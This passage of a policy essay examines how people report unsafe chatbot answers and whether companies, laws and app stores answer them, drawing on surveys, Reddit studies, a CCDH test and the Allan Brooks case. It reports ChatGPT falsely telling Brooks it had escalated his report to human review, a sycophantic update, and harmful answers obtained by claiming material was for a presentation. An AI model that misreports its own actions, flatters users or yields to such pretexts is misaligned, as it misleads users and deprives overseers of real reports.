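No study appears to have measured generalised reciprocity as a motive among people who report chatbot outputs. Researchers could start by asking people who have seen a dangerous answer, including those who didn't report it, whether they think other users' reports have protected them.

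The survey can't show how much isolation matters either, because Cooper and Zafiroglu didn't compare ChatGPT with a version in which users could see one another's feedback. Of 78 people who hadn't given feedback through the interface, 27 hadn't known they could and 21 lacked the time or interest, which are more basic obstacles than isolation. The respondents were mostly young, and the researchers recruited some of them from AI forums, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

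ChatGPT's "Safety or Legal concern" label may now lead more users to think about danger as well as performance, but each of them is still the only person who has seen the answer.

### Complaints that people take to Reddit

Some users share feedback where other people can see it. About a fifth of the people in the survey, 103 in all, had shared feedback about ChatGPT through other channels. The most common was X, used by 42 of them, while 17 had used Reddit and only ten had contacted OpenAI directly, for example by email.

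In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from November 2022 to June 2025. After removing duplicates, very short comments and irrelevant posts, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used a language model to sort the problems people described into seven categories from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On a sample of 200 items, the model chose the same category as the researchers 87% of the time.

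Problems with reliability, such as false or inconsistent answers, averaged 61.3% of the total across the chatbots. Safety problems averaged 6.39%. One person in the safety category said a chatbot update was like watching a friend being lobotomised. Another said ChatGPT had advised turning off a security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger.

The safety figure probably understates how often people describe dangerous answers, because a wrong dose could easily be classed as a false answer and counted under reliability. However, Li and colleagues collected top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that other Reddit users found interesting or funny. The figures therefore reflect what people discuss on Reddit and don't measure how common each problem is. The "user-reported risks" in the paper's title are things people wrote on Reddit, so the figures also don't measure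 how many safety reports companies receive.

These discussions still give some support to the view that people will report for one another's sake. Thousands of people have described private conversations to strangers without pay, so privacy doesn't keep everyone quiet. Unlike a private chat, a public post lets other users reply that the same thing happened to them, and lets the person who posted see that the warning has reached someone. That person may also gain upvotes and a good reputation, which makes indirect reciprocity a possible motive too.

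Posting publicly can feel more private than reporting to the company. The parent could use a pseudonym, crop the screenshot and leave out the child's age. A report made inside ChatGPT may give OpenAI the whole conversation and identify the account it came from.

But people also post on Reddit to vent, get sympathy, make others laugh or find a workaround. Li and colleagues analysed what people wrote and didn't ask them why they posted. The company also may not learn about the problem from a post. Cooper and Zafiroglu found it unclear whether forum discussions affected how OpenAI developed its models. Even if staff read the parent's post, a cropped screenshot might not show which version of the model gave the dose or what the parent had asked earlier.

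A company could combine the two by letting people who send a report also publish a version without personal details. Other users could then say whether they had received the same answer. Some practitioners would probably welcome this. In the interviews by Deng and colleagues, one practitioner ran focus groups of four to six users because the users inspired one another, and another struggled to tell whether a harm one user identified mattered to others. The company would have to check reports before publishing them, since a public collection of answers about weapons could help people build them. An answer that gave a wrong dose would be much safer to publish, as long as the right dose appeared beside it.

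### What one report is worth

The main counter-argument is that correcting a shared model can protect far more people than removing one post. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, together with other labelled data, to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to state falsehoods. Feedback sent in private thus helped to improve answers for others, but OpenAI pooled it with so much other data that nobody could tell what their own feedback had achieved.

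To use invented figures, if a flag has a 10% chance of removing a post that 5,000 more people would otherwise see, it protects 500 people on average. A chatbot report might have only a 0.1% chance of correcting an error, but if a million more people would otherwise see that error, the report protects 1,000 on average. The chatbot report then protects twice as many people on average, although it is a hundred times less likely to succeed.

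Reporting a post can easily protect more people than reporting a chatbot error. If only 1,000 people would encounter the error, the same report protects one person on average. Some posts also reach more people than most chatbot errors do. The deepfakes of Swift averaged about 1.4 million views an hour, so removing them an hour earlier could have prevented more than a million views.

Even when a report is very valuable, the person deciding whether to send it may not know that. A post on X shows how many people have viewed it, but a parent who asks an AI about a painkiller can't see how many others have asked about the same one. A company could tell users that other people may be getting the same answer. That might persuade altruists and people with a sense of duty to report it, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to feel grateful.

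A shared model also spreads the effects of bad feedback, as probably happened with the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that a jailbreak had produced. A sincere report can also be mistaken. If a parent misreads a medicine bottle, reports a correct dose as dangerous, and the company changes the answer without checking, every later parent who asks could get a wrong answer.

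## Whether those who report unsafe AI outputs get an answer

Research on potholes, rubbish and blood donation suggests that people are more likely to help again after a reply or a visible result. There is very little evidence about whether AI companies give either to people who report unsafe outputs. The best evidence is one small test and one user's case, both from 2025 and both about ChatGPT. OpenAI's promises to reporters and the legal rules are better documented, but both leave large gaps.

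### Twenty reports from a simulated teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of online platforms, tested whether OpenAI replies to reports. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened an account as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for a severely restricted diet.

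The next day the researchers picked the 20 most harmful answers and reported each separately through OpenAI's online content-reporting form. They watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after the reports. The reply didn't indicate which report it was answering, address the harmful answers or explain how Mimi could take the matter further.

OpenAI tells people on the current version of its *Report Content* form that they "should receive a communication" confirming that their report has arrived. If OpenAI made the same promise in September 2025, Mimi should have received 20 confirmations.

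The test covered one company, one account and one fortnight. All 20 reports came from the same person on the same day, so staff may have treated them as a single complaint and answered it once. Even if OpenAI had handled each report separately, one reply in 20 would be consistent with a true reply rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. OpenAI may also have used the reports without telling anyone, but Mimi could not have known that.

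CCDH also had a reason to publicise a bad result. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported the findings on 30 October, while the European Commission was considering stricter regulation of ChatGPT. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI. The method is simple enough for others to copy, but nobody appears to have published a replication.

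Later tests looked at different messages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a November study in which the same group again posed as children. ChatGPT's answers were harmful 41% of the time, and OpenAI almost never notified parents when a child appeared to be in crisis. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts.

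The failure of these alerts is a reason to check whether promised messages arrive, though it doesn't show how OpenAI treats people who send reports, because the company's software triggers the alerts. OpenAI also seems to be putting more effort into notifying parents than reporters. According to Constantin, since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on another alert for accounts it pauses.

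### A report that existed only in the chat

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted nearly a month, and the transcripts run to more than a million words. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

Once Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, he wanted OpenAI to fix it for other users. He first told ChatGPT that the company needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When Brooks questioned this, it told him that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later he asked what had happened to his report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a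 serious incident.

ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot couldn't start a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation.

A false confirmation that a report was received can be worse than no reply, because a user who believes that staff are already reading the report has no reason to try another route. The company never receives the report, so it isn't even counted as unanswered. Brooks was suspicious enough to try again. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

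Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly. A company could also give the chatbot a working tool for filing reports. Upset users probably find it most natural to complain to the chatbot, and the tool would turn those complaints into safety reports. Triage would get harder, though, because a chatbot that tends to agree with people might offer to escalate almost anything.

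Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He offered the full transcripts and said he was afraid others might not be as lucky. After some exchanges with an automated screening system, he got a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored about him.

Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He said he was reporting psychological harm and wanted safety or legal staff to see it. OpenAI answered with general information about hallucinations and advised him to give bad responses a thumbs down. He then sent more detail, with files of excerpts, but the company still didn't engage with it.

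Brooks therefore did better than Mimi if one counts only replies. But a reply about the wrong subject may discourage a reporter as much as silence would, because it suggests that nobody has read the report. A company that measured its service by the share of messages answered would have recorded his case as a success.

His emails also fit the hopeful view of why people report, because he gave concern for other users as a reason and kept trying after several useless answers. But he had suffered serious harm and had a month of evidence, so he was probably far more determined than a parent who has seen one wrong dose.

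This case can't show how support staff usually respond, because journalists and Adler studied it partly for being extreme. Adler sympathises with OpenAI, which receives an enormous number of questions and has many support staff who aren't equipped to help people in crisis. The Pulitzer Center described a similar shortage among the people who review disturbing chats. But Brooks's report would have been easy to check, because he had offered the evidence and, as Adler found, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him.

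### What OpenAI promises reporters

The reply a user can expect from OpenAI depends on how they report and where they live. OpenAI's instructions for giving thumbs-down feedback in ChatGPT don't mention a reply. The company does promise a receipt for reports sent through its web form.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* comes closest to promising people an answer about the outcome of their reports. It commits the company to telling them, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action because of their report. That qualification lets OpenAI decide when to reply. The promise also covers only enforcement, such as restricting an account. If a parent's report about a painkiller dose led OpenAI to correct the model, the company might have taken no enforcement action and so have nothing to tell the parent under this promise.

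The web form also seems better suited to content that someone else has published. OpenAI asks for the content's web address, if there is one, and says it will notify the "content owner" if it takes action. A private conversation has no public address unless the user shares it, and it involves no other user.

Some of the conditions could discourage a parent who isn't sure about a dose. Reporters must attest that their information is truthful, accurate and complete, and OpenAI warns that it may act against people who send obviously unfounded notices. The company needs some protection against junk reports, but these warnings could keep an honest user from reporting. A sentence saying that people may report a suspicion would help.

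OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* says the company aims to finish reviewing British users' reports within 10 business days, but will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share. A user who hears nothing after two weeks can't tell whether OpenAI has fixed the problem or dismissed the report.

OpenAI promises in *The Australian Online Safety Act* to acknowledge reports made on its Australian form, and aims to review them in the same time. But the form is for complaints that OpenAI is breaking Australian online safety law. Australians can also take such complaints, and reports of illegal content, to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, though a wrong dose given in a private chat is probably not the kind of content it handles.

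Other companies may offer reporters less, and many have no channel for reporting flaws. There are too many ordinary users to give each one the kind of feedback that Anthropic planned for its invited bounty hunters, so they depend on a system that can send useful answers in bulk.

### What companies publish about reports

Published totals could show people who have never reported anything that strangers' reports had led to corrections.

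The main figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* are about what the company passes to authorities. From January to June 2026, it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. It also received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These figures don't include a worldwide total of safety reports from users, or how many of those reports led to a change.

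OpenAI publishes more about the EU because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI explains that it counts notices from users and trusted flaggers by the type of violation the reporter alleged. Staff sometimes decided that the content broke a different rule, and closed other reports without action because they found no violation. The figures are therefore a better measure of what people reported than of actual violations.

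The response times can also be misleading. For some broad categories, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then publishes the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a category has three subcategories with medians of one hour, two hours and 200 hours, and that 98% of the reports are in the slowest. The published figure would be two hours, although about half of the reports took at least 200 hours.

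According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group that tracks AI transparency found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly publish incident reports. Incident reports usually cover what went wrong rather than what users complained about, so even these three companies may disclose little about how they treat users who report problems.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a six-monthly Community Safety Report on violence and other safety issues. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. It will describe how OpenAI detects and responds to problems, and include anonymised examples and policy changes. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI hasn't listed the statistics the report will include.

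OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many led to charges, so the number is hard to interpret. A count of user reports alone would be just as hard to interpret. If it doubled, there might be twice as many dangerous answers, or OpenAI might have made the reporting button easier to find.

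### A proposal for measuring harm directly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a better measure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They argue that companies offering generative AI should publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain how it checks for it and report how often users encountered it. It would also describe its safeguards and assess how well they work. Where the harm involved a breach of the company's terms, it would also describe how it enforces those terms and assess how well that works.

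The proposal covers content that people use to harm others, such as sexual deepfakes, and harmful content that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person. It also covers people who rely too heavily on a chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice, including the parent with the wrong dose. This breadth is the proposal's main advantage over counting reports, because users can't report harms they don't notice.

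A company wouldn't need to read every conversation. Software could pick out those about medicine from a random sample, and a qualified person could check whether the answers were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software can't do the whole job.

User reports would be much more informative alongside such a measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that pharmacists check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations about medicines and find 20 dangerous answers. If users had 10 million such conversations in six months, they probably received about 20,000 dangerous answers. If the company received 100 valid reports about them, users reported about one in 200. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true reporting rate would be between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%.

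With that reporting rate, a company could test whether outcome notices made users more likely to report dangerous answers or whether users were simply seeing more of them. Publishing the rate might discourage people who contribute only when others do, because they would learn that 199 out of 200 dangerous answers go unreported. The company could publish the number of corrections next to the rate, so that readers also saw what the few reports had achieved.

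Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to resist publishing the reports. Hiring experts who can judge medical or legal answers in many languages would be expensive, and the results could embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. Companies may also treat information about how people use their products as a commercial secret. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies currently leave others to bear the consequences of their mistakes, and that governments should require the reports if companies won't publish them voluntarily.

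They don't discuss users' privacy at length, but it is a further difficulty because people would have to read some private conversations to check the answers. Removing names would help. The company could also ask users to volunteer conversations, although volunteers might not be typical. The proposal wouldn't work for models that people run on their own computers, since no company would have the conversations.

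### Receipts and decisions under EU law

Article 16 of the DSA gives reporters the clearest right to an answer. It requires hosting services, which store information that their users provide, to offer an easy way to report illegal content. If the reporter gives an email address or similar contact details, the service must confirm receipt without undue delay. It must also notify the reporter of its decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose any use of automated tools in reaching it.

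The article sets no fixed deadline, and someone who reports anonymously gets no reply. It doesn't require the service to tell the reporter what it changed beyond the reported content. Still, Mimi would have learned from such a notice which of her reports OpenAI had decided on.

OpenAI says in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that it provides a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16. It also lists ChatGPT among the services its 2025 transparency report covers. These statements don't establish whether Article 16 applies to every private ChatGPT answer.

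Shared links, published GPTs and posts on OpenAI's forum look like ordinary hosted content, because users choose to store or publish them. But a lawyer could argue either that the user provided a private answer by asking the question, or that OpenAI provided it because its model wrote it. In October 2025 a Commission spokesman said that language models might fall under the DSA, but that the Commission would have to decide case by case, according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*.

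The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, without resolving this point. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* dates the designation to 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI puts the average for ChatGPT's search feature at about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to children and to users' mental health.

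Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. They think the chat function might count as a system related to search, which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessment. It is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Even if it does, the receipts and decision notices come from the rules for hosting services, so ChatGPT's status as a very large search engine doesn't by itself entitle the parent to either.

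CCDH (2026) has asked the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots, and to give them their own category when it reviews the law in 2027. That would remove much of the doubt. But Article 16 covers only illegal content, and a chatbot answer that mistakenly gives the wrong dose is dangerous but not obviously illegal. The same may be true of some answers Mimi reported. Unless the EU also widened the article, a company could comply with it fully and still leave many safety reports unanswered.

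The designation may at least produce much better evidence than a test of 20 reports from one account. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study serious risks and whether its safeguards are adequate. A researcher could ask how many reports about self-harm OpenAI received from EU users, how many it answered and how long it took.

### Reporting to California

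California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents directly to the state. The reporter has to give the date, briefly describe what happened, explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and say whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

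Very few user reports would qualify. The law covers catastrophic risks, which CalMatters describes as events such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people, or theft or damage of more than $1 billion. It also covers some cases where developers lose control of a model. A wrong dose given to one child, or even Brooks's month-long delusion, would almost certainly fall outside it.

The law also treats developers and members of the public differently when they report incidents. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. The law doesn't require the office to tell members of the public that it has received their reports or what it decided.

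One argument for this difference is that developers know their systems, while an open public channel could fill up with mistaken or malicious reports, as happened to curl's bug bounty. But a member of the public might be the only outsider to notice a problem that a developer has missed or would rather not disclose. To limit the work for staff, the law could have required them to sort every public report and investigate only the credible ones.

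The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. This may encourage companies to be frank, as confidentiality does for pilots who report to NASA. NASA publishes individual reports, but California's office will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from 2027.

That annual publication will cover incidents that the office has reviewed. Public reports that staff chose not to review might not appear in the totals. A low figure could therefore mean that few people reported incidents, or that the office reviewed few of their reports.

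### Buttons that app stores require

App stores can make companies provide a reporting button, because they decide which apps to distribute. Google Play's policy on AI-generated content requires apps that generate such content to let users report offensive material without leaving the app. Developers are supposed to use these reports to improve their filters and moderation. Apple's review guidelines require apps with user-generated content to include a way to report offensive material and to respond to concerns promptly, although it is less clear whether this covers a chatbot's answer to one person.

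These rules apply to small developers that may have no safety team and would otherwise offer no reporting button. But Google's rule doesn't entitle users to confirmation that their report was received or to notice of the outcome, and Apple's doesn't define what counts as a response. A developer could provide the button and still leave users as uninformed as Mimi was.

### How the channels compare

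The table compares what a person who reports an unsafe output can expect from each channel. For OpenAI's web form and support team, it also includes what happened to Mimi and Brooks.

| Channel | Receipt | Outcome notice | Visible fix | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's thumbs-down menu | Not promised | "As appropriate" | None promised | EU only |
| OpenAI's web form | Promised, but Mimi got one reply to 20 reports | "As appropriate", and Mimi got none | None promised | EU only |
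| OpenAI's support team | Brooks got replies | Brooks got none | None promised | None found |
| Article 16 notice of illegal content | Required if the reporter gives contact details | Required on the same condition | Only if public content disappears | Required |
| California's public channel | Not required | Not required | Not required | From 2027, for reviewed incidents |
| Button required by Google Play | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

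Article 16 gives people who report the best chance of an answer, but it suits public posts much better than a chatbot's private replies. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose in a private chat, no channel reliably offers more than confirmation that the report was received, and CCDH's test casts doubt on even that.

The lack of receipts should be the easiest gap to close, since software can send one with a reference number and a copy of the reported output. Telling people what came of their reports takes more work. If a company received 10,000 safety reports a month and staff spent five minutes writing to each person, the work would take about 830 hours a month, or roughly five full-time employees. Grouping reports about the same error could reduce this. If 300 people reported the same wrong dose, staff could send them all one message explaining the change once engineers had corrected it.
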